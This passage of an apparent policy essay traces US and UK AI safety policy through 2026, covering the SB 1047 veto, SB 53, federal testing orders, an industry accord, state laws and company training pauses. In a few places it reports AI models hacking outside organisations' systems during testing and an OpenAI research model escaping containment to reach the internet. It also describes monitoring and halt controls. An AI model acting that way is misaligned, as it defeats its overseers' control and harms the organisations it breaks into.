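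In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill set strict standards for even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not it was used in a risky setting. He demanded empirical evidence, as Legal Dive reports, but also wrote that the state could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe" (quoted by California Compute). The bill's main sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, complained that the companies still faced "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers.

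The objection about false security is weak, because if small models may also be dangerous, the law should cover them too, not leave the large ones out. The demand for evidence was more serious, because Newsom acted on it. He asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended more openness from companies, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which requires all three but has no shutdown requirement. In Casper and colleagues' terms, Newsom rejected a bill with substantive rules and accepted one made up mostly of process rules.

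### Safety as the distraction

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in 2025. CIO Dive reports that he considered the requirement to submit safety test results too burdensome and bad for innovation.

Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety" and that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He added that when large companies ask for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the companies. Andrew Ng had given senators much the same warning in 2023. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, Britain partly because it thought the text included too little about national security.

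In his speech, Vance made a new version of the distraction claim, that worrying about safety gets in the way of economic growth rather than of work on present harms.

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which presented competition with other countries as a reason to remove rules. But the plan also recommended research on understanding and controlling AI systems, government testing of leading models for national security risks, better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and plans for responding to AI incidents. Several of these are close to no-regret measures, and CNAS had recommended some of them. The Trump administration kept much of the preparation that the Biden administration had wanted, but dropped most of the requirements and justified what remained on national security grounds.

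### From Mythos to the June order

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. CIO Dive calls this a "striking about-face" and traces it to the debut of Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding ways into computer systems.

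The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the government first set up this testing under Biden. Trump revoked Biden's order but kept the testing office under a new name, so when Mythos appeared the government already had people who could examine such a model. This is good evidence that building capacity early gives a government useful options later. The office had cost little compared with strict rules, and it proved useful to a president who had campaigned against Biden's AI policy.

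On 21 May Trump decided at the last minute not to sign an order that would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model before release. Technology executives and some of his advisers thought that was too long. CPO Magazine says the abandoned draft also had more compulsory elements, but CIO Dive says the review period was the only significant difference from the final version.

Trump signed that version on 2 June. Companies may now give the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, and agencies must set up a clearinghouse for information about security flaws, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the order does not require a licence or advance approval.

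That same month, the government was much stricter with Anthropic. It put export controls on the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both models off the market until Anthropic had improved their security, as described in Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Companies in the "voluntary" review system therefore know that officials can compel them if need be.

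But outsiders can't tell when officials would do so. In August the White House reviewed its testing framework with the leading companies and decided not to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country couldn't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Officials may have had security reasons, since it is easier to train a model to pass a published test. But secrecy prevents outside researchers from checking whether the tests measure the right dangers. Critics quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) feared that it would also give the companies included in the review a head start over smaller ones.

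### An accord, a new name and a task force

Over the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed the testing incidents in which their models had entered other organisations' systems. On 29 September Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the companies should set up:

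- The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and poor alignment, and makes sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor checks it again.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

This is more specific than the promises of 2023. But the auditors report to the company's own board, and the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The accord leaves open turning the measures into law later.

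The companies and the White House disagreed about how much they had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance again preferred working with companies to regulating them.

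The executive order that Trump signed the same day makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). An official who uses the phrase may therefore mean an ordinary chatbot rather than the superhuman machine that Bostrom and others warned about.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and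 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. He used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a body of this kind for American stockbrokers. That body can fine or expel its members, and the commission can overrule it. An AI version would be much weaker without a public regulator behind it.

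### State laws and federal bills

The binding American rules come from the states. The details of New York's law below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the details of Illinois's law come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Takes effect | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
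| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Meet similar duties and, from 2028, pay for independent audits every year |

Illinois will require the outside audits that the six companies promised in the accord. All three laws produce information, but none limits how dangerous a model may be. A $1 million fine is also tiny for a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, the threshold for New York's main duties.

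The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would put oversight of the most advanced AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, told Nolan that this oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus", but two months later Trump put the head of that apparatus in charge of his task force.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that safety campaigners consider weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under the draft, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evidence that clear may come too late or not at all. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

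### Britain three years after Bletchley

Britain has kept the institute that Sunak founded, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. On 1 December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network. A government that relied on the companies' own tests could not have learned this independently. British officials can also test their plans against the five scenarios for 2030.

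Legislation has been much slower. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to place binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. In December 2026 the Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* addressed Andy Burnham's government, three years after Gill and Shepley had asked Sunak's to prepare. Think tanks publish advice for ministers whatever the government has done, so this doesn't prove that nothing has improved. Still, Britain is clearly better at assessing the abilities of AI models than at deciding how to respond to them.

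### Pauses and a delay

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and testing its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes what changed afterwards. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also review a model before the company uses it internally and again before release. These changes matter more than the 11 days of lost training because they will still be in place for the next model.

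Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei said the company would put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse are better, though smaller-scale research continues.

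The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. This is plausible because Anthropic's researchers can keep working and its competitors don't have to wait. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time well. For instance, its engineers might fix a weakness that would have let someone steal the model, which would make a catastrophe less likely without changing when dangerous AI arrives.

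### What changed officials' minds?

Forecasts seem to have had little direct influence. The White House used them in 2016 as a reason to put the problem off. The largest survey of AI researchers found that their predicted dates had become much earlier, but its results came out in January 2024, after the Bletchley summit. Predicted dates for AGI kept getting earlier in 2025 while the US government was removing rules. The national security specialists surveyed in 2026 expected human-level AI soon, but their expectations may be as much a result of the year's events as a cause of the new policies.

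Arguments had more effect once people could see what AI could do. Bostrom's argument was available in 2016 and changed little. In 2023, after ChatGPT came out, Sunak quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction as a reason to act. The clearest example is California, where Newsom asked for evidence, received expert advice and signed SB 53, which largely followed that advice. He signed it before any of the 2026 incidents, as New York's governor did with the RAISE Act in December 2025. But SB 53 also required less of companies than the earlier SB 1047, so weaker industry opposition may equally well explain why it became law.

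Visible events are the explanation that best fits the federal record of 2026. The testing agreements and the June order followed Mythos, which was a demonstration of ability, not an accident. The accord followed the testing incidents and has a clause about hacking. OpenAI's September pause followed a failure of its own containment. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the executives had heard the warnings but acted only after the hacking. Anthropic's delay is a partial exception. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, though the company had disclosed four by then.

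Rivalry with China is harder to test as an explanation because it was present throughout, so it can't by itself explain why American policy changed direction in 2025 and again in 2026. China's DeepSeek alarmed Washington in January 2025, but Republicans had promised the previous July to repeal Biden's order, so the change of president explains the repeal better. Rivalry probably helps to explain why the measures of 2026 were so mild, since it gives every company an argument against a long review. But its effect is hard to separate from that of the companies' wish to release their products quickly.

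### What exists and what is only promised

Much of the preparation announced by December 2026 has not started yet.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government testing in Britain and the United States | Operating, mostly by agreement with companies |
| California's reporting and whistleblower rules | In force |
| OpenAI's new limits on training | In use |
| Anthropic's training delay | Under way until January |
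| New York and Illinois laws | Passed, but not yet in force |
| Compulsory audits in Illinois | Due in 2028 |
| The accord's four layers of control | Promised, with no legal penalty for failure |
| An industry standards body | Under discussion |
| A federal law on the most advanced models | Proposed |

Suppose an American company discovered this month that its newest model could help a novice make a deadly virus. California would require the company to follow its own published safety framework. Federal officials could ask to test the model, and might use export controls again to keep it off the market. But no federal law was written to let them order the company to stop training it, so they would have to use a power meant for something else or rely on the company to stop voluntarily.
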